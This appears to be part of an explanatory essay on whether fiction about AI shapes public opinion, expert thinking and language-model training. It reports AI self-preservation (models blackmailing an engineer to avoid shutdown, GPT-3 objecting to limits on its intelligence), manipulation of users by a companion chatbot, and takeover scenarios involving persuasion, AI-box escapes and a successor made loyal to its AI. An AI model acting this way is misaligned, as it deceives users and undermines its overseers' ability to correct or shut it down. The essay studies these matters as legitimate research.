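For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), Nader, Toprac and colleagues surveyed 1,222 Americans in spring 2020, using quotas to match the population in age, education and gender. Respondents judged how realistic the AI was in 15 films, series and games. *Black Mirror*, an anthology series about technology, ranked first, with 56.9% calling its AI realistic, and *Her* ranked second with 54.2%. The figure was 47.0% for *Westworld* and 35.1% for the *Terminator* films. The survey didn't include *Ex Machina*.

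It's hard to know what people meant by "realistic". One person might have meant that a lonely man could fall in love with a voice, and another that companies would soon sell such a voice.

The researchers then looked for two signs that entertainment shapes beliefs, starting with where people said they got their information. Those who named entertainment were no more likely than others to believe that AI could take over the world, at least not by a statistically significant margin. They were somewhat more likely to believe that AI could take jobs or spy on people, but so were those who named the news.

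This comparison relies on people knowing where their ideas came from, but they often don't, as in the experiment with invented facts that De Smedt and De Cruz describe.

The second sign was *perceived realism*, how far an audience member thinks a work shows its subject as it is or could be. Nader and colleagues compared people who agreed that entertainment media represent AI realistically with people who disagreed. The percentages here are calculated from their published counts. The first and last rows exclude people who gave a neutral answer about the belief.

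| Belief | Among those who find entertainment realistic | Among those who don't |
|---|---|---|
| I could have an emotional relationship with an AI | 42% | 15% |
| AI could take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| AI could replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| AI could run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |
| I am optimistic about the future of AI | 83% | 64% |

The biggest difference is in openness to a relationship. Of the people who found entertainment realistic, 153 (42%) said they could have one and 208 said they couldn't. Of the others, 23 (15%) said they could and 126 said they couldn't. Nader and colleagues describe the first group as "nearly 4 times more likely" to say they could, but that overstates the difference, because 4.0 is the odds ratio (153/208 divided by 23/126) and 42% is less than three times 15%.

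The odds ratio for belief in a takeover is only 1.3, and the evidence for this link is weaker than the paper reports. The printed p-value is .005, which would mean that if the two beliefs were unrelated, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in about one in 200 surveys. But the counts are 108 of 455 people against 33 of 175, and the same chi-square test on those counts gives a p-value of about .19, or roughly one survey in five. The printed figure is probably an error. This survey therefore gives little reason to think that people who find AI fiction realistic are more likely to expect a takeover, though the counts for the other four beliefs do support the links the paper reports.

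The result on relationships is statistically solid, but the causation could run in either direction. Someone who can already imagine loving an AI will naturally find *Her* believable, whether or not a film gave them the idea. Younger people, men and people in cities were also more open to such a relationship, and the comparison doesn't adjust for age, sex or where people live.

In the whole sample, 56.8% said they could not develop an emotional relationship with an AI or feel affection for one. They may be right, but people don't always predict their own reactions well. The first two keepers in Yudkowsky's AI-box games expected to keep the AI contained, and both let it out.

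### Science fiction fans

University of Delaware's *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors impacting views* (2020) reports that 67% of Americans who often watch science fiction favoured doing more to develop AI, compared with 55% of those who don't watch it. One might expect less support from people who watch a lot of films about dangerous machines.

These figures come from the same survey in which people gave their first thoughts about AI. Science fiction fans differ from other people in many ways, though. In a later analysis, Brewer and colleagues adjusted for education, income, gender, politics, religious attendance, interest in technology news and other factors, and found no statistically significant link between watching science fiction and support for AI. When the researchers interviewed 1,205 of the same people again about six months after the first interviews, science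 fiction viewing didn't predict whether their support had risen or fallen either.

Links did appear within smaller groups. Among people who regularly followed technology news, keen science fiction viewers were more supportive than non-viewers, scoring 2.89 against 2.30 on a scale from 0 to 4. But among the keen viewers, those who often talked about technology with friends, family or colleagues scored 1.77, against 2.65 for those who hardly ever did.

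Brewer and colleagues suggest that news coverage of AI, which was mostly favourable, made the menacing machines seem exaggerated. Conversation may have had the opposite effect because frightening machines are more fun to talk about. That is plausible, but nobody recorded the conversations. Together, all the combinations the researchers tested explained less than one additional percentage point of the variation in people's attitudes.

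In a 2015 survey of 1,541 Americans, people who watched more science fiction were more afraid of autonomous robots and AI, even after the researchers, Liang and Lee, adjusted for demographic differences. Pintér (2026) describes the survey in *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, a Hungarian review of research on AI and robots in science fiction.

The two findings are compatible, because a person can fear a technology and still want more of it. *Artists or art thieves* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,035 Americans about AI image generators. Respondents who watched more science fiction were more likely to support AI art, and also more likely to believe that the generators will take jobs.

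Research on robots shows a similar pattern. *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes*, which covers 287 people, reports that those who had seen more robot films had more positive attitudes to robots, whether the films were positive or negative. Mental Floss' *Movies May Ease Fear of Robots, Study Finds* describes another study in which people who could recall more robots from films liked robots better, even if the ones they recalled were threatening. Neither result shows that films make people like robots, because people who already like robots presumably choose to watch more films about them.

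People's reasons for mentioning a film also matter. Pintér describes work by Hughes and Kitzinger, who held 20 focus groups and 45 follow-up interviews in Britain about genetically modified crops, stem cells and nanotechnology. Participants often brought up science fiction, but many did so jokingly or critically. They used it as shorthand for views they already held rather than as a source of facts.

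Such shorthand can still be useful in politics. Nader and colleagues report that after the New York police acquired robotic dogs from Boston Dynamics in 2020, many residents thought of "Metalhead", a *Black Mirror* episode in which similar machines hunt people. City Council members pointed out the resemblance when they attacked the plan, and the contract ended in April 2021. The episode gave opponents a vivid comparison, but they might well have objected to police robots without it.

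### Experiments with reminders, pictures and a whole film

Surveys can't separate the effect of watching science fiction from existing differences between people who watch it and people who don't, but an experiment that randomly assigns what people watch can.

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tried a mild version of this with autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. They describe the results in Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for the public. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series on a list they had seen. Half answered before giving their views on the weapons, so that fictional robots would be fresh in their minds, and half afterwards. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" in the questions changed people's answers.

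Neither the reminder nor the label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, but this is another correlation. Their opposition was even stronger when the film questions came first. That difference is better evidence of cause because the researchers controlled the order of the questions, but it appeared only among the keenest viewers.

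Pintér reports that Young and Carpenter also found that viewers of frightening series such as *The Terminator* were more likely to oppose the weapons than viewers of hopeful ones such as *Star Trek*. The films may have caused this, or people who already distrust military machines may prefer *The Terminator*. When Young and Carpenter asked people to explain their fears, only a few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral, philosophical or tactical reasons.

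In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) randomly divided the 1,936 people in the Delaware survey into groups. One group saw pictures of a Terminator robot, the Skynet logo and Ultron. Other groups saw household assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, friendly-looking real robots, or no picture. Separately, some people read a sentence saying AI could improve lives, some read that it could "spell the end of humanity", and some read both or neither.

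The pictures had no significant effect on their own, but they had a slight effect in combination with the text. Support for AI was lowest, at 2.22 on a scale from 0 to 4, among people who saw the film robots and read the warning. It was highest, at 2.70, among those who saw the household assistants and read the hopeful sentence. Pintér concludes that science fiction films may fundamentally affect public acceptance of AI, a much stronger claim than this experiment supports.

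Even with a bigger sample, both experiments would measure only the effect of one more reminder of AI takeover films. *The Terminator* came out in 1984, so the comparison groups had lived with it for decades too. If decades of such films had made everyone more suspicious of AI, both groups would be equally suspicious and the experiments would find no difference.

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues avoided part of this problem by showing people a whole film they hadn't seen before. They randomly assigned 56 students to watch either *Robot & Frank* (2012), about an ageing jewel thief and the robot that looks after him, or *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a science fiction film without robots. The students then answered questions about robots that care for elderly people.

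People who had watched *Robot & Frank* had a much clearer idea of what such a robot could do. The difference was one point on a five-point scale, and it was nearly the same two weeks later. But the viewers were not significantly more willing to use or buy a robot. The difference in willingness was 0.16 points straight after the film and 0.12 points two weeks later.

Appel and colleagues emphasise an indirect effect. The film gave students a clearer idea of care robots. Students with a clearer idea felt that the robots fitted their own lives better, and students who felt this were more willing to use one. Random assignment tested only the first link. The other two are correlations among the students, and someone who already liked the idea of a care robot may have given favourable answers to both sets of questions.

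The experiment had so few participants that it could also have missed a real effect on willingness. The margin of error runs from about a third of a point less willing to two-thirds of a point more. *Robot & Frank* is a friendly film, and the researchers say that a story about a dangerous invention might have had a more negative effect.

These results suggest that a film can quickly teach people what a machine might be like without changing whether they want one. Viewers of *Ex Machina* may likewise have come away with a clear picture of how a confined AI could manipulate its keeper and no new opinion about how likely that is. But nobody has tested this by randomly assigning people to watch that film or a different one and then asking them about AI.

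### Essays on AI risk

The closest test of open argument about dangerous AI was a 2016 experiment that used essays. About 3,000 readers of the blogger Scott Alexander took part, and he describes the experiment in Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*. The last digit of each reader's birth date determined which of five essays the reader was assigned. Four argued that advanced AI could be dangerous, and the fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a computer simulation.

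Average concern about AI risk rose by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 10. The four essays on AI raised concern significantly more than the placebo did, but the differences between the four were too small to distinguish from chance. About two-thirds of the effect remained after a month.

Alexander also asked readers to rate how likely separate steps in the argument were. Their rating rose from 6.4 to 6.8 for a superintelligent AI turning hostile, and from 6.8 to 7.1 for such an AI defeating humanity. It stayed at 7.3 for a human-level AI becoming superintelligent within 30 years.

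Half a point is about 6% of this scale's range. In the 2025 study of political persuasion, a short message from GPT-4o moved people by a similar amount, 6.1 points out of 100. The audiences and subjects were very different, but half a point looks like a fairly ordinary result for a single piece of writing.

The readers were far from typical. About 60% already knew the debate at least fairly well, and only 2% had never heard of it. Many of them liked Alexander's writing, and he had written one of the four essays. A commenter suggested that people might have raised their scores out of politeness, since most could tell that the essay was trying to convince them. Alexander had asked only half the readers for a rating beforehand, which reduces this problem because the others had no earlier score to raise, but they could still have given a higher score to be polite.

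*Life 3.0* is closer to these essays than to *Ex Machina*, since Tegmark openly argues that people should prepare for powerful AI. The essays' effect on readers' concern is therefore a rough guide to what the book might do, but it doesn't show what the opening story about the Omegas adds. The story might make the book more persuasive, because absorbed readers argue less with what they read, or it might make the danger easier to dismiss as science fiction. Finding out would require giving one group of readers the full book and another group the book without the story.

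### Fear of being manipulated

None of these studies separately measured the belief that an AI could get its way by manipulating people. Nader and colleagues gave people a list of ten things AI might be able to do, which included taking over the world, replicating human interaction and developing relationships with humans, but not deceiving or manipulating anyone. Some of the 228 people who ticked "take over the world" may have imagined news channels like those of the Omegas, and others an army of robots. Alexander asked his readers to rate the chance that a hostile AI would win, but not how they thought it would win.

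In other surveys, people say they worry about "digital manipulation", which Nader and colleagues list as a recurring concern along with privacy, cyberattacks and surveillance. But the phrase could easily cover faked photographs or targeted advertising, in which a human does the manipulating. Someone could be very worried about these and still think it absurd that a machine might persuade someone to let it out of a locked room.

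A survey in Britain by Cave and colleagues, which Pintér also describes, came somewhat closer. They asked a representative sample about four hopes for AI and four matching fears:

- living for ever, or losing one's identity
- freedom from work, or becoming useless
- having one's desires fulfilled, or becoming estranged from other people
- gaining power over others, or facing a revolt by the machines

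Only two of the eight ideas in the survey, freedom from work and living for ever, caused more excitement than worry. Even the hope that AI would fulfil one's desires, which is roughly what Samantha offers Theodore in *Her*, made people more worried than excited. The survey measured how people feel about these ideas, but not whether films caused those feelings. The fear of estrangement is also different from a fear of manipulation, since a man might drift away from his friends because he prefers a perfectly honest machine.

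The one claim about *Ex Machina* in Pintér's review comes from Sartori and Bocca's survey of Italians, which found much more fear of AI among those born between 1997 and 2003 than among older people. The researchers blamed this partly on dark science fiction such as *Black Mirror*, *Westworld* and *Ex Machina*, but that is their explanation rather than a survey finding. Young people may also worry more because they have more of their working lives ahead of them.

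In another study in the review, Kumar and Rukmini had 128 engineering students watch science fiction films and read an article about humans and robots. Afterwards, nearly half thought a technological takeover was realistic. As Pintér points out, it isn't clear what the students thought beforehand, so the films might have raised that share, lowered it or left it unchanged.

Pintér concludes that science fiction gives people a common set of references for thinking about AI, but that its effects depend heavily on context. He found few experiments that measure those effects directly and no long-term studies. A better experiment wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could randomly assign people to watch *Ex Machina*, a *Terminator* film or a romantic comedy. They could ask participants, before the film and again some months later, how likely a confined AI would be to persuade someone to release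 it and, separately, how likely it would be to use force. This would measure only the effect of watching one film, and a decade of such stories could affect a society quite differently.

In a Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, which Our World in Data includes in a comparison of surveys, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In Nader's 2020 survey, 48.8% were optimistic about the future of AI and 19.8% were pessimistic. The questions are too different to show how much opinion has changed. But if it has become much gloomier since 2020, films from 1984 and 2014 are unlikely to be the main reason, because people had had years to watch them by then.

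## What the stories did to expert opinion

Researchers write down their reasons, so a film that changed their minds about AI should have left clearer traces than one that changed the public's. Any of these would be good evidence:

- A researcher says that a film or book changed their view.
- A researcher gives it as a reason for a claim about AI.
- A researcher builds an experiment or a forecast on its plot.

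A passing mention of a story is weak evidence that it changed an expert's opinion. Someone who uses *Ex Machina* as an example has presumably seen the film and expects readers to know it, but may have held the same opinion for years. Similarity between an expert's ideas and a story is also weak evidence, because a researcher and a screenwriter can get the same idea from an older source.

### From the research to the stories

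Vinge, Yudkowsky and Good had all discussed AIs that get their way by persuasion long before Garland wrote *Ex Machina*. Barrat drew on conversations with people who work on AI. If experts find Tegmark's Omega story plausible, that may be because he is an AI researcher himself.

Film-makers still borrow from this work. *Escape Experiment*, a French short film shot in 2023 for about $3,000, follows a confined AI that tries to reach the internet one night. Only its programmer and a janitor are there to stop it. The director says the idea comes from Yudkowsky's games, though Yudkowsky deliberately left janitors out of them.

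### Films as examples

Eden wrote his 2016 paper for policymakers on behalf of the Sapience Project, a London think tank. He contrasts careful arguments about AI risk with the "pulp" plots of films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. He says most serious writers expect the danger to come from machines that are indifferent to people rather than ones that hate them. He considers *Ex Machina* and *2001* more rational. Ava fits his distinction fairly well, since leaving Caleb behind looks more like indifference than hatred.

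Eden also thinks some science fiction has contributed greatly to our understanding of how AI might behave, but he doesn't say which stories or what anyone learned from them. *Ex Machina* gave him a good example of something he already believed. It can't have started his interest, because he and his colleagues had been holding conference sessions on the subject since 2009, and their book of essays came out in 2013, before the film.

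Other experts have used films in the same way. Eden mentions a 2014 article by Stephen Hawking and colleagues, including Tegmark. It opened with *Transcendence*, a film then in cinemas about a scientist's uploaded mind, and warned readers not to dismiss intelligent machines as science fiction. The film was there to get people's attention, and the argument didn't depend on it.

The "Garland test" is better evidence of influence, because Shanahan took an idea from *Ex Machina* and gave it a name that other people could use. But the test concerns consciousness and offers no reason to think that a confined AI could persuade its keeper to release it.

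*Her* seems to have influenced how one company presented its product. In May 2024, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT that could hold a spoken conversation, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the word "her". The film had given him an idea of what the product was, or at least a quick way to describe it. *Her* is not a takeover story, so the post doesn't show what he thinks about manipulation.

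### Persuasion without a prisoner

The best-known essays on AI persuasion after *Life 3.0* have little in common with *Ex Machina*. *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) considers what would happen if software for changing people's minds improved faster than people's defences against it. Its examples are programs that work out which messages succeed, feeds that choose people's news, chatbots, and "coaches" that tell a human persuader what to say next. None of these needs general intelligence or goals of its own.

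Kokotajlo argued that the printing press and radio may each have given persuaders an advantage for a time. He also argued that language models were improving quickly, and that a program can learn from millions of conversations, far more than any human persuader will ever have. He expected slow progress and a modest effect, but thought that even a modest effect could make societies worse at noticing and solving problems, including dangerous AI. He gave a 5% chance that persuasion tools would matter more than misaligned AI.

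Kokotajlo's scenario also differs from Tegmark's, in which the Omegas move everyone towards one programme. He expected rival ideological groups to use the tools, often on their own followers, who would welcome help in becoming more faithful. He thought the likely result was fewer and stronger ideologies, each harder to leave.

Kokotajlo's essay refers to fiction, but his argument doesn't depend on it. He borrowed the name "Imperius Curse" from the Harry Potter books for a message that makes its target obey. He thought such messages presumably wouldn't work on humans but might work on AIs, because an attacker could steal a copy of an AI and try out endless messages on it. He later added a very short story by Jack Clark in which officials start an online quarrel to distract people from an unpopular rule, and the general in charge goes home to find that his daughters no longer trust the law.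 He also recommended a report on a repeat of the AI-box experiment, but his argument doesn't depend on that either.

Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, tried to define strong persuasion more precisely in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), an essay based heavily on Carl Shulman's ideas. In her hardest test, a person talks for as long as they like to a charismatic AI character, knowing that it may lie and fake evidence. The AI passes if there is an even chance that the person then trusts it above other sources for the next few days. In an easier test, an AI companion passes if there is an even chance that, after some months, the person has grown attached to it and it affects their opinions about as much as a charming, opinionated partner would.

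Barnes estimated a 15% chance that AI could pass the hard test at least a year before it could make long-term strategic plans, and a 30% chance for the companion. She called these "very made-up numbers". She had several reasons for doubt:

- People evolved among others who tried to manipulate them, so easy tricks probably don't exist.
- MKUltra, the CIA's research programme on mind control, had little success.
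- Political canvassing seemed to have very small effects.

An AI has much more time to give each person than human persuaders do. Training it would also be affordable. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for five million hours of conversation, or 30 million ten-minute chats.

Barnes could use real customers as examples of emotional attachment to AI, without relying on the more vivid example of *Her*. Xiaoice, a Chinese chatbot developed by Microsoft, reportedly had two to three million users of its "virtual lover" service. Some users of Replika, a companion app, advised others to shut it down when they weren't using it, because it had said that it suffered when left alone.

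Barnes mentions the AI-box games, along with canvassers and spouses, as a guide to what the most persuasive humans can do. Her argument doesn't rely on any film, but she expects films to influence other people. In her pessimistic forecast, the public is confused about whether chatbots have feelings and forms its opinions by "drawing heavily from scifi".

She thought persuasion was perhaps ten times less dangerous than misaligned AI in general. Kokotajlo replied in a comment on the essay that she had focused on exotic possibilities and neglected ordinary ones. He worried more about AI making censorship a hundred times cheaper and propaganda twice as effective, with no charming characters involved. This scenario is much closer to the Omegas' news channels than to Ava, but he reached it by asking what existing technology could do if governments and movements used it more aggressively.

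### From Altman's post to the scenarios of 2025 and 2026

In October 2023 Altman brought the idea to a far larger audience. He wrote that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence, which might lead to "some very strange outcomes". The post had 3.7 million views by the time it appeared in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*. Fox News noted that he didn't explain what the outcomes might be. He also gave no reasons for his prediction. The 2026 contest in which AI beat champion debaters has since partly supported it, at least for typed conversations about policy.

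In the 2025 Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Altman said that most people who think about AI safety worry either about bad people using AI or about an AI that takes over on purpose. He found a third possibility scarier, that AI models might "accidentally take over the world". If everyone talks to the same model and it keeps learning from them, he said, it could gradually convince them all of something without anyone intending it.

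Altman traced this worry to someone once telling him never to believe that propaganda doesn't work on you, because the propagandists just haven't found the right thing for you yet. His interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that as a professor he finds people pretty hard to persuade. Neither mentioned a film or offered data in this exchange, although large experiments on AI persuasion already existed. Altman's scenario would also make a poor film, because it has no villain, no escape and no moment when anyone notices what is happening.

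Later writers have continued to describe takeovers by persuasion. TakeoverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* describes one possible sequence of events and lists the capabilities an AI would need. Its sources include Anthropic's November 2025 report on a cyber-espionage campaign that used AI. TakeoverBench says it can't predict how a takeover would happen, only that scenarios like this become possible once AIs have those capabilities.

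A forum post, *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, argues that an AI would first try to persuade the heads of AI companies, who are fond of what they have made and got their jobs partly because they expect AI to turn out well. This is a guess about a few people's characters, but it identifies targets that the stories tend to overlook. In *Ex Machina*, the young employee gives in to Ava, while the founder who built her trusts her least.

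The most influential scenario of 2025 was probably *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form by Kokotajlo and several others. In it, an AI called Agent-4 has to design its successor and plans to make it loyal to Agent-4. Researchers have since turned that passage into a test question for real models. This meets the third standard, an experiment built on a plot, but the plot came from AI forecasters rather than a film-maker.

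Any influence of *Ex Machina* or *Life 3.0* on how these writers think about persuasion is hard to see in their arguments. The stories may have influenced them without their knowing it, but Kokotajlo and Barnes give reasons that a reader can check without having seen or read either work.

### Terminator pictures and hopeful scripts

Some researchers think films have misled their own field. Altmeyer and colleagues complain about exaggerated claims that AI is close to human-like general intelligence. One paper they criticize, co-written by Tegmark in 2023, reported that language models had learned maps of the world. The evidence was that a place's latitude and longitude could be estimated from a model's internal activity as it processed the place's name.

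Altmeyer's team fed rough coordinates, mixed with a lot of random data, into a small untrained network and could still recover an approximate map from its internal activity. Finding a map inside a model is therefore poor evidence that the model understands geography.

They blame the exaggeration on commercial pressure, on people's readiness to see human qualities in machines, and on media pictures of robots that threaten mankind. Their experiment supports the technical point but doesn't test whether the pictures affected any researcher. They also cite an experiment by Kloft and colleagues in which people did better at a task when they wrongly believed that an AI was helping them, even after reading a negative description of it. That fits the complaint quite well, because a hostile robot on a magazine cover could frighten people and still make them think more highly of AI's abilities.

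The same stories can also make the danger easier to ignore, because people can dismiss it as science fiction without reading or answering the argument for it. One argument that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) reject in *AI Risk Skepticism* is that there is no clear path from current tools to "sci-fi-like" horrors.

Emilia Javorsky directs the Futures program at Tegmark's Future of Life Institute. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, she recalls that when the institute began talking about AI risk, every article about its work "had a Terminator in it". She says this image suggests a scheming, malevolent machine, whereas real AI systems have no malevolence or human intent.

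The institute has responded by paying for different stories. Its Worldbuilding Competition asks teams to invent futures with friendly AI, such as one where AI shares out goods fairly. It also helped set up the Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest, for television scripts in which AI does some good. The winner of the first contest, held in 2022, set its story in a town where AI serves everyone equally until a rare murder shakes the residents. The institute has also been preparing a free course on inventing such worlds.

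Javorsky argues that "you can't mitigate risks that you can't imagine", and that people also need to imagine good futures before they can aim for them. Yudkowsky, however, worries that people who borrow an author's imagination stop using their own. Both could be right, depending on whether a story starts a discussion or ends it. A hopeful script is no better evidence of what will happen than *The Terminator*. The contests show that people who work on AI risk believe stories matter, but not whether they are right.

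Scientific American also describes MIT Media Lab research on what people expect from a chatbot. People who expect it to be manipulative tend to set off a hostile exchange in which it behaves as they feared. So a story could affect an AI through the person who talks to it, as well as more directly.

### Stories as training data

In pretraining, language models learn from enormous amounts of text, including novels, plot summaries, scripts and arguments about dangerous AI. Garland's screenplay for *Ex Machina* is on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and training data, so some models have probably been trained on it. Developers then teach the model to act as a helpful AI assistant. If most of the AIs in its pretraining text lie and scheme, the model may have learned to associate being an AI with that behavior.

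Kokotajlo noticed something like this in 2021. In another comment on Barnes's essay, he described asking GPT-3, an early language model, for its opinion of an imaginary bill to restrict chatbots. In five attempts, it supported the bill twice, opposed it twice and gave one confused answer. One reason it gave for opposing the bill was that the restrictions could limit its own intelligence. Kokotajlo thought that chatbots would pick up saying they were afraid of being shut down once people were talking about it, without companies having to teach them.

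*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea by training several small models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model was trained on ordinary text, mostly from the web. For another, the researchers removed most text about AI, along with text about evil non-human characters such as HAL. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus millions of computer-written documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AIs in difficult situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

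The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios, told it that it was an AI assistant, and asked it to choose between two actions. The bad choice usually gave the AI some advantage, such as more power or avoiding a shutdown. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers used the other 1,503 to test whether the effect would spread to situations the documents did not cover.

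| What the model read | Bad choices, situations the documents covered | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most AI material removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

What a model reads about AI clearly affects its choices, but the bad examples had only a small effect. Choosing at random between the two options would produce the bad choice 50% of the time, so the model that had read about badly behaved AIs showed no overall preference for behaving badly. The extra documents also made no difference in the situations they didn't cover. The good examples had a large effect in both sets, much larger than removing the AI material.

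Training the models as assistants changed the results again. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read ordinary text still made the bad choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one that had read about well-behaved AIs. The model with the extra bad examples now did better than the one with ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. But when they added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm lasted.

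This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fiction. The added documents included science-fiction passages and film plots, but also imitation research papers, news articles, lectures and textbook chapters. The filter removed serious discussion of AI as well as stories about AI villains. If training on text about scheming machines is harmful, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's essays could do as much harm as *Ex Machina*. The researchers also trained only one model of each kind, and picking an answer to a short question is very different from carrying out a task over days with real tools.

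In 2025 Anthropic put AI models from several developers into invented situations, in some of which they could avoid a shutdown by blackmailing an engineer. Its own Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of trials. A member of Anthropic's alignment team said the exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison 2026). These researchers had learned from storytellers how to present a risk, though not necessarily from any particular film.

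A dramatic test scenario has a drawback if the model recognises it as drama. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) say they think Claude treated the situation as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI in such a story to act. They say it "most likely learned" these expectations from science fiction. In one scenario, the model behaved much worse when the researchers gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that it was partly playing a character.

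Anthropic then trained a model on 14 million tokens of new stories about AIs that behave well. The stories weren't specifically about blackmail, but the model misbehaved significantly less in the tests. A larger set of stories, together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter public version, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test. Anthropic adds that its checks still can't rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic.

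The success of the good stories doesn't prove that bad stories caused the problem. Kutasov and colleagues got an even bigger improvement without fiction about AIs, by training a model on conversations in which it advised people on their own ethical dilemmas. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests from 22% to about 1%, but that doesn't prove that a lack of such advice had caused the blackmail.

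An Ars Technica report, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"*, quotes a firmer statement in which the company blames "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". That includes forum arguments and warnings from safety researchers as well as novels and films, although the headline mentions only science fiction. To isolate the effect of fiction, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models on the same non-fiction about AI and include fiction about AI in only one.

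Blackmail also involves a threat, and Ava never threatens Caleb. A model could learn her gentler methods from *Ex Machina* as easily as it could learn to scheme from *The Terminator*, but it would also find plenty of examples in love stories and books about con artists that have no machines in them.
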